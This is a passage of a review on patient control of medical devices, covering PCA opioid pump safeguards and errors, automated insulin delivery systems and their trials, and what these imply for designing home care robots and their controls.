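Opioids usually make people very drowsy before slowing their breathing dangerously. A patient who has had too much falls asleep and stops pressing the button, and the drug wears off. This safeguard needs no sensor or software, but it works only if the patient is the one who presses the button.

A patient who becomes too sedated stops pressing the button, but this safeguard fails when someone else presses it. *PCA by Proxy* (2005), a Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority advisory to hospitals, describes a woman whose pump delivered morphine at 1 mg an hour plus 1.5 mg per press, with an eight-minute lockout between doses. A doctor found her boyfriend pressing the button for her. Her blood oxygen saturation had fallen to 40%, when a healthy person's is above 95%. The staff stopped the pump and gave her pure oxygen until she improved. The lockout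 would have allowed eight presses an hour, adding 12 mg to the background flow.

Professionals have made the same mistake. The advisory also describes a 72-year-old woman who was barely responsive after cancer surgery and could not tell anyone whether she was in pain. Over 48 hours, nurses often pressed the button for her, even though her blood pressure was seriously low and her breathing very shallow. Her heart and breathing stopped, and she died months later without regaining consciousness. Her pump allowed 1 mg every ten minutes and at most 6 mg an hour. The hourly limit added nothing, because a ten-minute lockout already restricts a patient to six doses an hour. The pump would have allowed 288 mg over the two days.

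A background infusion also weakens this safeguard, because the drug keeps flowing while the patient sleeps. Ocay and colleagues cite studies in which it raised adults' risk of respiratory depression (dangerously slow or shallow breathing). It also seems to add little relief. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU* (Califano, Caldonazzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison after heart surgery in which patients with a background infusion used about 50 mg of morphine, while those with only the button used about 29 mg.

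Some children may be an exception. *A practical guide to acute pain management in children* (Gai, Naser and colleagues, 2020) describes a Toronto children's hospital that adds a background infusion for severe constant pain, such as pain after surgery for a curved spine. The hospital's pain team reconsiders the infusion every day and, after an operation, tries to stop it within a day or two. The guide cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in children's pain, opioid use or adverse events with and without a background infusion.

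### How well PCA works

The main review comparing patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) with opioids given by staff is Cochrane's *Patient controlled opioid analgesia versus non-patient controlled opioid analgesia* (2015). It pooled 49 randomized trials in patients recovering from surgery, with 1,725 patients on PCA and 1,687 in control groups. None of the PCA groups received a continuous background infusion of opioids.

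| Outcome | PCA | Opioids not controlled by the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Pain over the first 24 hours, on a 100-point scale | 9 points lower | |
| Pain over the first 48 hours | 10 points lower | |
| Satisfied patients | 81% | 61% |
| Opioid used in the first 24 hours, as intravenous morphine | 7 mg more | |
| Patients with itching | 15% | 8% |

Other side effects were about as common in both groups, and patients went home no sooner. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate to low in quality. A difference of nine or ten points is small, and the extra opioid may account for some of it. The gap in satisfaction is more striking. Patients may like having control or may just like not waiting for a nurse, and the pooled figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

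Results from intensive care, where nurses look after fewer patients each and can respond sooner, suggest that waiting is part of the explanation. Califano and colleagues list three trials after heart surgery, with 66 to 80 patients each, in which PCA did about as well as nurse-controlled opioids. But another trial found better relief with PCA, and a meta-analysis of more than 600 patients found that those using PCA had less pain at 48 hours and used more opioids.

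How patients receive opioids may matter less than one would expect. *Oral Versus Patient-Controlled Opioids Analgesia for Total Knee and Hip Arthroplasty*, by Kahlon, Dhillon and colleagues, combined nine trials with a total of 726 patients who had a knee or hip replaced. Pain at rest differed little or not at all between patients who took opioids by mouth and those on PCA. This is encouraging for home care, where a robot is far more likely to bring a tablet than to run a drip.

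### Programming errors and missed warnings

The best-known count of PCA errors comes from a warning about proxies that the main US hospital accreditor, JCAHO, issued in December 2004. According to the news report *JCAHO* (2005), US medication error databases held 6,069 reports of PCA errors. Patients were harmed in 460 of these cases, and five of them died. Someone other than the patient had pressed the button in 15 of the 460 cases: a family member in 12, a nurse in two and a pharmacist in one. One of the five patients died after a nurse pressed it. Motamed attributes only 12 cases to proxies, which matches the number for family members alone.

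Proxies therefore account for about 3% of the harmful errors in these reports. The true share may be higher, since a relative who pressed the button has a reason not to report it. The databases also don't record how many patients used PCA without an error, so we can't calculate a patient's risk from these figures. The figures do suggest that PCA errors are unusually harmful. *Patient-controlled pain med can increase risk of errors* (2009) summarizes a later study of more than 9,500 PCA errors, which found that 6.5% caused harm, compared with 1.5% of medication errors in general.

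The most common errors in that study involved the wrong dose or quantity, according to PSNet, a patient safety website run by the US government. Many such errors start when staff program the pump. *Acute Pain Management*, a clinical handbook, attributes around 30% of PCA errors to programming and cites a very uncertain estimate that they kill between one in 33,000 and one in 338,800 patients.

Entering the wrong drug concentration is especially dangerous because it undermines every limit at once. Suppose a nurse loads a syringe containing 5 mg of morphine per milliliter but programs the pump for 1 mg per milliliter. When the patient presses for 1 mg, the pump delivers a full milliliter, which contains 5 mg. Its 20 mg limit now allows 100 mg, and its display and records look normal throughout. The Pennsylvania advisory recommends that two clinicians independently check the patient's identity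 and the pump's settings before use and at every refill. Ocay and colleagues also propose pumps that scan a barcode on the drug.

Errors of this kind were uncommon in an analysis of 82,698 patients at one hospital, cited by Ocay and colleagues. In that analysis, 0.19% of patients experienced an error related to the PCA device, most often a programming mistake. About 63% of the affected patients had an adverse outcome, which could be nausea, poor pain relief or something more serious.

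*Sicherheit und Monitoring der patientenkontrollierten intravenösen Analgesie* (Emons, Maring and colleagues, 2020) surveyed German hospitals and received answers from 193 that used PCA, covering roughly 50,000 treatments in six months. The hospitals reported 335 potentially life-threatening complications, or about one in 150 treatments. Nearly all the patients recovered after closer observation or a stay in intensive care, but three suffered lasting harm and one died. The complication rate is rough because only a quarter of the invited department heads replied and most hospitals estimated their patient numbers.

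In the same survey, 52% of hospitals said that some patients had been overwhelmed by operating PCA, while 9% reported programming errors and 3% reported other people tampering with the dose. Safety therefore depends as much on choosing suitable patients as on setting the right dose limits. Califano and colleagues consider PCA unsuitable for people with delirium, dementia or other relevant cognitive impairment, because patients have to understand the button and press it unaided.

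Staff may notice respiratory depression too late even when the patient is suitable and the pump settings are correct. *Fatal Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA) Opioid-Induced Respiratory Depression* (Fazio and Firestone, 2020) describes a 69-year-old man who had an operation on his neck and upper spine. His pump had no background infusion, and staff checked on him as often as his orders required. He was awake and taking part in his care until 2:45 a.m. At 4:05 a.m. staff found him unresponsive, and he later died.

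He had kidney disease, took another drug linked to respiratory depression and had needed extra oxygen that evening. Fazio and Firestone do not report that anyone else pressed his button. Falling asleep may not protect such a patient, because it prevents only the next dose. The drug from earlier presses is still in the body, and other medicines or illnesses can add to its effect.

Periodic checks are a weak safeguard. Ocay and colleagues point out that a nurse's visit rouses the patient, who then breathes faster and seems more alert. A patient can also deteriorate soon after a visit. In 42% of the respiratory depression cases in a US database of malpractice claims, a nurse had assessed the patient less than two hours before anyone noticed the problem. Fazio and Firestone therefore recommend continuous monitoring for every patient on opioid PCA. A finger sensor can track blood oxygen, while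 a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath and can reveal weak breathing sooner, particularly in patients on extra oxygen.

Only 31% of the German hospitals had a fixed schedule of extra checks for PCA patients on ordinary wards. Hospitals that reported complications monitored patients more closely than those that reported none. They may have noticed more complications because of the closer monitoring, or tightened their monitoring after something went wrong. The monitoring itself probably does not cause complications.

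### When someone else may press

The 2004 warning recommended telling relatives in writing not to press the button and considering a tag on it saying that only the patient should use it. PSNet's *Patient controlled analgesia by proxy* (2016) notes that the accreditor has since retired the warning, but similar advice still exists elsewhere. *Consensus Summary on the Clinical Application of Patient-Controlled Analgesia for Pain Management*, a 2024 Chinese expert statement by She, Yu and colleagues, allows only the patient or an authorized person to press the button.

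Authorized proxies exist because some patients cannot use the button. The Toronto hospital offers PCA to any child who understands that pressing the button relieves pain, and hospitals with an age rule typically set the minimum at six. For younger children and those who cannot understand PCA, a nurse or parent may press the button instead. *The Society for Pediatric Anesthesia recommendations for the use of opioids* (Cravero, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) concludes that this is about as safe and effective as ordinary PCA if the hospital has approved a program with training and monitoring. This conclusion is based on observational studies, not randomized trials.

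Others are more cautious. Ocay and colleagues consider it less safe for nurses to press the button than for patients to do so, but they consider nurses better prepared than relatives. They warn that a parent may press it while a child sleeps to spare the child pain on waking. Motamed accepts proxy use, mainly by nurses, for children who cannot manage PCA, except those with developmental and neurological disabilities. These children are among the most likely to need a proxy, and their pain is also harder to judge.

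The boyfriend in the Pennsylvania case and a trained parent both press the button for the patient, but the parent must first check whether the child is in pain, how easily the child wakes and how the child is breathing. Permission to press adds no safety without these checks, which replace the limit that the child's own drowsiness would have set.

Well-meaning staff can also leave the patient out entirely. The Pennsylvania advisory mentions a patient in severe pain who replied "What button?" when staff asked about using the PCA button. A nurse had been pressing it all night, and nobody had explained it to the patient.

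### What refused presses reveal

A press during the lockout delivers no drug, but the pump can record it. Gai and colleagues divide the number of presses by the number of doses delivered. Ideally the ratio is 1, and a ratio above 2 may mean that the pain is poorly controlled. A patient who presses 24 times in eight hours and gets ten doses has a ratio of 2.4.

Patients may also press the button because they are anxious or want to sleep. Some children press whenever a green light on the button shows that the lockout is over, even if they have little pain. Giving these patients more of the drug would be the wrong response. If a patient's pain is returning too soon, Gai and colleagues suggest raising the dose by 10% to 20% or shortening the lockout from six minutes to five, provided there are no worrying side effects. Fazio and Firestone also treat repeated refused presses as a reason to consider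 closer monitoring, because a patient in unrelieved pain may be at risk.

A low count can mislead as well. Gai and colleagues describe patients in pain who don't press because they fear an overdose or addiction. Motamed warns that PCA can mask the pain of a new problem, such as a heart attack or a blocked artery in a leg, so staff need to ask why a patient's use has changed. The record is useful as a prompt to talk to the patient, but it cannot replace that conversation.

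### Four designs for a pain pump

Patient-controlled analgesia (PCA), as hospitals use it, is one of several ways to divide control between a patient and a pump. Shneiderman sketches a pump design for each quadrant of his chart of human control and automation.

| Human control | Automation | Pump design |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular times |
| Low | High | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, activity and body sensors |
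| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger, within a lockout and a total limit |
| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software chooses a suitable dose and prevents overdose |

Shneiderman acknowledges a basic weakness in the second row's automatic pump, whose sensors do not measure the pain the patient feels. The third row is ordinary PCA. He prefers the design in the fourth, which would also explain to patients why limits matter and connect hundreds of pumps to a hospital control center. Staff there would watch for unsafe use and power failures, review the records and collect data for better pumps.

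It is debatable whether patients have more control in the fourth design than in the third. In both, they decide when to ask for a dose, but in the fourth, software also varies the size of the dose, so patients can't be sure how much a press will deliver. That might make it harder for them to learn how many presses they need before a painful exercise session. The explanations Shneiderman wants would help only if they included the dose size.

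Parts of the fourth design already exist. Motamed describes two studies of pumps that adjusted the background flow. After spinal fusion surgery, patients with the adjustable flow used significantly less painkiller and pressed the button less often than those with a constant flow, with no difference in side effects. Patients who had their gallbladders removed also needed less morphine with a similar system. These results favor an adjustable background flow over a constant one, but they do not show that patients need a background flow at all.

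China has networked pumps that resemble Shneiderman's control center. She et al. describe a system, registered there in 2011, that sends data from each pump to a central station, which staff can follow on a computer, tablet or phone. Its software tracks how often patients press the button, how often alarms occur and how quickly staff respond to critical ones. Response time is sensible to measure because remote monitoring protects a patient only if someone can reach the bedside. A company monitoring the same data from a thousand homes lacks the nearby nurses that a hospital can send.

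### What carries over to a robot

The pump's settings translate fairly well into questions about a robot's task. The table applies these questions to a feeding arm and a robot that hands out as-needed tablets.

| Pump setting | Feeding arm | Medicine robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demand dose | One bite or sip | One tablet or sealed packet |
| Lockout interval | Until the mouth is empty | The prescriber's minimum gap between doses |
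| Cumulative limit | Rarely needed, except for a patient on restricted fluids | The most the patient may take in a day |
| Background infusion | Bites on a timer | Doses on a schedule |
| Refused presses | Requests for food before the arm is ready | Requests for medicine before the next dose is due |

Small doses are the easiest feature of patient-controlled pain relief to copy in a care robot. A pump that delivers 1 mg at a time limits the harm from a single mistake and lets the patient judge the effect before asking for more. For the same reasons, a robot that hands over one tablet is safer than one that brings the bottle.

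The interval should depend on how long an action takes to take effect. An injected opioid takes several minutes. Tablets act more slowly, and Gai and colleagues typically order them every three to four hours, with smaller extra doses available every two hours. A robot that used the pump's eight-minute lockout for tablets could hand over a dangerous number of them before the first had worked. For feeding, the wait should end when the patient signals that she is ready.

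Cumulative limits make sense only where harm accumulates. Painkillers build up in the body, and so can fluid in a patient with heart failure, but the tenth trip to fetch a book is no more dangerous than the first, so capping such errands would restrict the patient needlessly. Even where a cap is justified, it must never prevent the patient from stopping the robot, moving it away or calling for help, because that would be hazardous.

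One device already extends patient-controlled pain relief from injections to pills. Wirz, Seidensticker and Shtrichman (2021), in *Patient-Controlled Analgesia (PCA)*, compared the records of 44 hospital patients who used a device that delivers opioid pills to the mouth on request with those of 61 patients on intravenous PCA. People from the device's maker took part in the study, and patients were not randomly assigned, so it is weak evidence about which method is better. But delivering pills straight to the mouth addresses a problem that pumps don't have, which is that patients can save tablets and later swallow several at once. A robot that hands over tablets counts what it has dispensed, which may differ from what the patient has taken.

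The count can also be too low if the patient takes other drugs. Pennsylvania's advisory suggests prohibiting other painkillers while a patient is on PCA, but 16% of the German hospitals reported problems with additional painkillers and 14% with added sedatives. At home, a patient may have tablets left over from an old prescription or get some from a relative. A robot's cap limits only the drugs the robot gives, so the prescriber needs to ask about any others before relying on the cap.

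The natural brake in patient-controlled pain relief doesn't transfer well to robot feeding. It partly remains when a patient asks for each bite, since someone who is choking will probably not ask for more. Feeding on a timer removes it, just as a background infusion does in pain relief. One of the systems that Gupta and colleagues studied infers that a person is ready for another bite when they are not chewing or talking. Such an arm needs particular care, because a choking person may also have stopped doing both. Designers should test how it responds in that situation before anyone uses it alone.

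In many other tasks, carrying out a harmful request leaves the person just as able to repeat it. Someone with numb feet can keep asking for a hotter heating pad without feeling the burn. Memory loss can even make repeat requests more likely, since a man who forgets that he has taken his painkiller may ask for it again. For such patients, the limit and the record have to provide the protection that drowsiness provides in PCA, which means setting the limit lower or having someone check before each dose.

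Proxies are also harder to keep out of a home robot's controls than a PCA pump's. The pump has one button, usually within the patient's reach, while the robot may take orders from a phone or from anyone speaking in the room. Ocay and colleagues suggest a tag on the patient's thumb that would let only the patient activate a pump. A similar check makes sense for a robot that dispenses opioids, but it would be a nuisance for one that fetches slippers. The check would also exclude patients who cannot press a button and depend on a trusted person to do it, unless the robot can recognize that person too.

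The largest difference is that a home has no nurse nearby. Califano and colleagues explain that in a hospital, reaching the hourly limit prompts staff to reassess the patient. At home, the patient in the earlier example would reach her limit after two and a half hours and then spend 88 minutes in pain, unable to get another dose by pressing the button. She might take tablets from the drawer instead. The robot should tell her when the next dose is due and pass her repeated requests to someone who can assess her, preferably before she reaches the limit. If nobody can respond at night, the prescriber has to choose a drug and a limit that are safe without a response, even if they relieve less pain.

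## Letting a device adjust treatment, as in automated insulin delivery

Automated insulin delivery is a closer precedent than the pain pump for a care robot that acts unprompted, because it changes the dose every few minutes without the user pressing a button, even during sleep. People use these systems at home for long periods, and clinicians mostly see the records afterward. In *Long‐Term Performance of Two Systems for Automated Insulin Delivery in Adults* (Fisker, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), a study of 139 people in Denmark, the median user had been on automated delivery for 620 days with one system and 509 with the other.

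### How the loop works

In type 1 diabetes, the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so people have to inject it or wear a pump. With too little insulin, glucose rises, and a serious shortage can lead within hours to ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. Too much insulin causes low glucose, or hypoglycemia, which can leave a person confused or unconscious. An insulin pump keeps running even when the user is drowsy or unconscious, so the sensor and software have to slow or stop delivery when glucose falls too low.

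The sensor sits under the skin and reports the glucose level about every five minutes. An algorithm predicts how the level will change, and the pump adjusts the dose. The pump delivers a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and larger single doses, called boluses, which cover meals or bring down high glucose. The next reading shows the effect, and the cycle repeats.

A July comparison chart by ADCES (2026), the American association of diabetes educators, gives the rules for the main US systems. Control-IQ, the software in Tandem's pumps, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. If a woman's glucose is 150 mg/dL and keeps rising by 2 mg/dL a minute, it will reach 210 in half an hour, though real algorithms also allow for insulin already at work. Since 210 is above the threshold of 180, the pump raises the basal flow and may add a correction bolus, at most once an hour. If her glucose were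 110 and falling at the same rate, the forecast would be 50, and the pump would cut the flow, though it cannot remove insulin already in her body.

Meals are hard to manage automatically because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin acts. With most systems, the user therefore enters the grams of carbohydrate, ideally 10 to 15 minutes before eating, and the system then delivers a bolus. Exercise tends to make insulin more potent, so the user switches to a higher glucose target before a workout. Engineers call this a hybrid closed loop because the system makes routine adjustments itself, but the user has to report meals and exercise, which it cannot predict.

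### Three ways to divide control

Most commercial systems have many settings, including the basal rate for each hour, the amount of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and the correction factor, which is how far one unit lowers glucose. A clinician usually helps choose the starting values, and the user can change them later. But changing a setting may not affect what the system does automatically. According to ADCES, basal rates and the correction factor affect what Control-IQ does automatically, while on the Omnipod 5 only the glucose target does. Changing the other Omnipod settings affects only the doses the user orders herself. Anyone assessing a care robot should likewise check whether changing a preference in the app alters what the robot does when it acts alone.

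The iLet, made by Beta Bionics, gives users control over almost none of these settings. Someone enters the user's weight, and the device works out the rest and keeps adapting. The user chooses among three glucose targets and announces each meal as her usual amount, more, or less. Beta Bionics' *iLet Bionic Pancreas System User Educational Resource Guide* tells new users, "You will not know what these calculations are." Users can pause delivery but cannot edit doses or order extra insulin. Clinicians do not adjust the doses either, according to *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes* (Russell, Beck and Damiano, 2022).

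People with diabetes and their families built open-source systems years before companies sold anything similar. Users install the software themselves, usually on a phone that controls a commercial pump, and anyone can read the code. Lal, Braune and colleagues (2026), in *Fully closed-loop systems*, write that OpenAPS, one of the main algorithms, has more adjustable settings than any other system. Users can, for example, set the maximum size of an automatic dose. Clinicians mostly advise and support, and users who have a problem ask other users online because there is no company helpline. Dana Lewis, who co-wrote the review, is affiliated with OpenAPS, which is a reason to give its favorable claims somewhat less weight. Most of these systems have no regulatory clearance. An exception is Tidepool Loop, which came out of the same community, won clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration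 (FDA), and now runs the commercial twiist pump.

| System | Who can change what | When the sensor fails | How the user takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ | User or clinician: basal rates, correction factor, meal settings | After 20 minutes the pump runs at the programmed basal rate, and automation returns with the readings | Orders a bolus or turns automation off |
| MiniMed 780G | User or clinician: glucose target, duration of insulin action, meal settings | The pump runs at a steady rate set by the algorithm, then goes to manual mode unless the user enters a blood test in time | Uses manual mode, since she cannot alter a suggested bolus in automatic mode |
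| Omnipod 5 | User or clinician: glucose target, meal settings | After 20 minutes the pump runs at a steady rate set by the algorithm | Orders a bolus or switches to manual mode |
| iLet | User: glucose target only | Dosing continues for up to 72 hours if the user enters blood tests, then insulin stops | Changes to injections or another pump |
| Open-source | User: nearly everything, including the code | The pump returns to the basal rate the user programmed | Orders any dose, changes settings or turns automation off |

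Each fallback has a weakness. Control-IQ falls back on basal rates that someone may have last checked a year ago, when the user weighed less. The iLet avoids that problem because it has no manual mode, but it stops delivering insulin after three days without a sensor, which is dangerous for someone whose body makes none. ADCES calls a backup plan "vital" for iLet users and notes that the screen shows recent daily insulin totals, which can help in calculating injection doses.

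Users who cannot order a dose directly may try to get one by giving the device false information. ADCES warns 780G users against entering "fake carbs", or food they have not eaten, to get more insulin, and iLet users against announcing a meal to bring down high glucose. Either practice makes low glucose more likely, and on the iLet it also disrupts the device's adaptation. Robot designers should expect the same behavior. If a robot will not bring a second drink, the patient may tell it that she spilled the first, and its record of her fluid intake will then be wrong.

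### What the trials found

Researchers judge these systems mainly by HbA1c and time in range. HbA1c is the percentage of hemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects average blood glucose over the past two or three months. The usual goal is below 7%, which only about a fifth of Americans with type 1 diabetes reach. Time in range is the share of the day that blood glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

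For systems with many settings, an influential trial is *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* (Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2019), which compared a closed-loop system with a pump and sensor not connected by an algorithm. In Russell and colleagues' summary of the Control-IQ trials, time in range was 11 percentage points higher with the system, and HbA1c was 0.3 points lower among adults and adolescents. *Closed-loop therapy*, a review, lists a later Control-IQ trial in children aged two to six, whose parents have to announce meals to the system. *Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes* tested two older MiniMed systems in people aged 2 to 80. The main open-source trial is *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022). Its detailed results appear in a summary by the American College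 of Physicians, *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023).

| System | Participants and duration | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G or 770G | 252 people, 6 months | Injections | HbA1c 0.7 points lower in those who began above 8%, and 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL in the others |
| Control-IQ | 102 young children, 26 weeks | Pump with sensor, or injections | Time in range rose from 57% to 69%, against 55% to 56% |
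| iLet | 326 people aged 6 to 79, 13 weeks | Each person's usual method, with a sensor | HbA1c fell from 7.9% to 7.3%, against no change from 7.7% |
| Open-source | 97 adults and children, 24 weeks | Pump with sensor | Time in range rose from 61% to 71%, against a fall from 58% to 55% |

These gains are all worthwhile. iLet users spent 2.6 more hours a day in the target glucose range than the comparison group. Medical Xpress' *Automated insulin delivery ups time in target glucose range* (2022) reports a gain of 3 hours and 21 minutes a day for the open-source system. Nobody in either arm of the open-source trial had severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis, but two people using the system withdrew because of connection problems.

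Ten of the trial's 219 iLet users had an episode of severe hypoglycemia, meaning they were impaired and needed someone else to treat them. The 107 people in the comparison group had three episodes. The rate was 17.7 episodes per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 in the comparison group. This difference could easily be chance (P = 0.39), but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. Neither group had ketoacidosis.

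The trial also recorded 214 episodes of high glucose among iLet users and only two in the comparison group. Most came from failures of the infusion set, the tube and soft needle that carry insulin under the skin. Staff had to report these failures only for the iLet, which biases the comparison against it, and iLet users spent less time with high glucose overall. Still, the algorithm can't fix a failed infusion set. It can increase the insulin dose when glucose rises, but if the tube has come loose, the insulin won't reach the user until a person finds the fault and changes the set.

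The iLet trial also involved human help in other ways. Those using the device made 64 unscheduled visits, against 12 in the comparison group, partly because the protocol told them to contact trial staff about problems that the others took to their own doctors. Two children needed injections of long-acting insulin because their glucose stayed high while the iLet was already giving the most its software allowed, and the clinicians could not raise that limit. A company planning to withhold settings from clinicians has to decide in advance what they should do when a patient's needs fall outside the device's limits.

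### Why these results cannot rank the designs

Comparing the trials in the table is a misleading way to judge whether users should have more control or less. In the MiniMed trial, the automated group had 1.82 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 patient-years, about a tenth of the iLet's rate. But people in the iLet trial who kept their usual treatment also had about six times the MiniMed rate, so differences in the participants, definitions or reporting must account for much of the gap.

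The iLet's measured effect in its trial depended on which participants were included. Across all participants, it lowered HbA1c by 0.5 percentage points relative to usual care. The reduction was 0.6 points when the researchers left out people who had already been using a hybrid system, and 0.7 points among those whose HbA1c started above 7%. Almost a third of the comparison group was using a hybrid system, so the difference between the iLet and usual care was smaller than it would have been against injections alone.

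The type of diabetes also matters. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 participants and found that automation added 22 percentage points to the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the normal range. This is about twice the usual gain in type 1 diabetes, but the difference should not be credited to better software. In type 2, the body usually still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly.

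Few studies directly compare automated insulin delivery systems. In February 2026, Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues wrote in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ* that no randomized trial had compared commercial hybrid systems with each other. In *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes*, Hejla, Hawke and colleagues (2026) reviewed past records of young people in British Columbia and found similar results for those using open-source software and those using a Tandem system. This is reassuring, but families willing to install their own software may differ from other families in ways that also affect glucose. To isolate the effect of user control, researchers would have to give everyone the same device and lock the settings for a randomly chosen half.

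### Doing without meal announcements

Researchers have tested what happens when people using automated insulin delivery stop announcing meals to the device. People often misjudge the carbohydrate in a meal or forget to enter it, which worsens their glucose control after eating (*On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*). In *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026) had adults use the same open-source system and announce their meals for 12 weeks. They then randomly assigned 36 of them to stop announcing and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. In the last two weeks, those who had stopped spent 66% of the time with their glucose in the target range, compared with 69% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day. The confidence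 interval runs from a small gain to a loss of an hour and a half a day, and many people would accept even a loss of that size to avoid counting carbohydrates at every meal.

Careful users may lose more by not announcing meals. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes a first trial of MiniMed's Vivera algorithm in 24 adults whose diabetes was already well controlled, with an average HbA1c of 6.9%. They spent 82.3% of the time in range when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they announced as they pleased. Announcing no meals therefore meant about two fewer hours in range each day than announcing every meal. The time they spent with dangerously low glucose hardly changed. Vivera also allows a lower glucose target than its predecessor, but most participants kept to 100 mg/dL and a few chose a higher one.

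Older, sicker patients are the most relevant to home care. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a crossover trial in 26 adults on dialysis, averaging 68 years old. They used CamAPS HX, a system that needs no meal announcements, for 20 days and their usual insulin treatment for another 20. Their glucose was in the target range 53% of the time with the system and 38% without it, and most participants reported spending less time on their diabetes. The one episode of severe low blood sugar during the automated period happened while the algorithm was not running, so periods when the automation stops need as much attention as its normal operation.

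CamAPS HX also shows that users can keep some control when a system takes over the calculations. Its two optional functions, "Boost" and "Ease Off", temporarily make insulin delivery more or less intense. *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* reports that the 24 teenagers in another trial could use them when needed, though researchers told them not to do so routinely. A care robot could have equally simple commands, such as "slower" and "farther away", so that patients can adjust its behavior without planning each movement.

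When a device needs fewer routine inputs, users can more easily forget the remaining ones. Lal and colleagues observe that users who no longer announce meals often fail to report exercise or illness, which are less frequent. Someone who never has to instruct a feeding robot might similarly forget to mention a sore tooth. The robot could ask about such changes once a day.

"Fully closed loop" can also mean that the clinician does less. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet, the maker of the Omnipod, uses the term for a system that doesn't need the patient to do anything at mealtimes or a clinician to set it up and adjust it later. In the company's 24-person trial in type 2 diabetes, participants spent 24% more time in range than on injections. A larger randomized trial will enroll up to 350 adults, according to Close Concerns' *Insulet initiates EVOLVE pivotal trial for fully closed-loop AID in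 T2D*. Reducing the patient's work is a separate choice from reducing the clinician's, so a buyer should ask which one a maker means by "automatic".

### Reviewing glucose records from a distance

All five systems on the ADCES chart can upload their data to the internet automatically, so a clinician can review several weeks of glucose records without a visit. Relatives can often follow the readings on their phones. The trials of remote review mostly tested it as a supplement to sensor use, whether or not a machine chose the doses, so they are better evidence about whether review helps than about how to supervise automation.

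In one trial, clinicians had a clear rule for when to act. *Systematic intensive therapy in addition to continuous glucose monitoring* enrolled 117 adults in Sweden and Norway whose HbA1c was too high despite wearing a sensor. For 18 weeks, one group received remote counseling in any week when their average glucose was at or above about 151 mg/dL. The other group had two ordinary clinic visits. HbA1c fell by about 1 percentage point in the counseled group and 0.2 points in the other. That is a larger improvement than some automated systems achieved, but the counseled patients started with higher HbA1c and received a lot of professional attention. The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from interpreting the data and how much from weekly encouragement.

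Children with very high glucose gained less from a similar service. In *Effect of an Intensive, Integrated Telehealth Intervention on Glycemic Control*, 105 children and teenagers had a period of weekly remote consultations and a period of normal care, in random order. The improvement was statistically significant but small. Less frequent contact can also help. *A randomized trial comparing supplemental video care and asynchronous remote monitoring* cites an earlier trial in which monthly video visits for young people lowered HbA1c by 0.8 points over a year. It also notes that the best frequency and form of contact are still unknown.

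These services improve treatment over weeks, but none of them would rescue someone whose glucose is falling fast at 3 a.m. The pump has to cut insulin delivery and sound an alarm, and someone in the house may have to bring sugar. A clinic that tells patients it can see their data should explain how often anyone looks at it, because they may otherwise assume that someone is watching all night.

### Where the comparison with care robots breaks down

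Insulin systems work well partly because a sensor can measure glucose every five minutes and clinicians agree on a target range. If the algorithm gives slightly too little insulin, the next readings show it and the pump gives more. Some care tasks allow similar feedback. For example, a bed that shifts a patient's weight to prevent pressure sores can measure the pressure on her skin and learn from each adjustment. It is sensible for such a device to follow the insulin model, in which the patient and clinician agree on the target and limits, the machine makes small corrections, and everyone knows what it will do if the sensor fails.

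There is no equivalent number for the quality of a meal. A feeding arm can count bites, weigh the plate and time the meal, but an algorithm that tried to improve those figures would probably hurry the patient and serve whatever she swallows fastest. No sensor can measure whether she felt treated with respect. She can tell someone, but asking her every five minutes would spoil the meal. The robot therefore gets much less feedback than an insulin pump, and it should leave more of the choices to her.

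Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes an October 2026 roadmap for fully closed-loop systems that gives users' reports about their lives the same weight as glucose readings. Under the roadmap, trials must show that a system reduces distress and improves quality of life for people who start out doing badly, without making others worse. If researchers demand this of a device with such a clear physical target, they should demand at least as much of a robot whose purpose is comfort.

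An error in a single insulin dose is usually small, and the pump can respond to it five minutes later, but a robot that drops a person during a transfer cannot undo the fall. The safe fallback also differs. A pump that loses its sensor can keep delivering a modest basal flow for a while, whereas a feeding arm that can no longer detect the patient's mouth has to back away and let someone finish the meal by hand.

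## Building controls that patients can use

Because sensors detect so little about how a meal is going, the patient has to guide a feeding arm with whatever movement or speech she has. Shneiderman offers six principles for interfaces that give people a lot of control over highly automated machines. In one of his examples, an elevator button lights up when someone presses it, a display shows the car approaching, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Passengers get where they want without knowing how the software schedules the cars. The table applies his principles to an arm that brings a fork to a patient's face.

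| Principle | An arm approaching a face |
|---|---|
| A consistent way to express an intention and revise it | The same command always brings the food, and the patient can change her mind while the fork is on its way |
| A continuous view of what matters | She can see the fork all the way, or hear where it is |
| Quick, small, reversible actions | The arm advances in short stages and can retrace each one |
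| Feedback on every command | A tone confirms "stop" as soon as she gives the command |
| Progress indicators | She can tell whether the arm is planning, moving or waiting for her |
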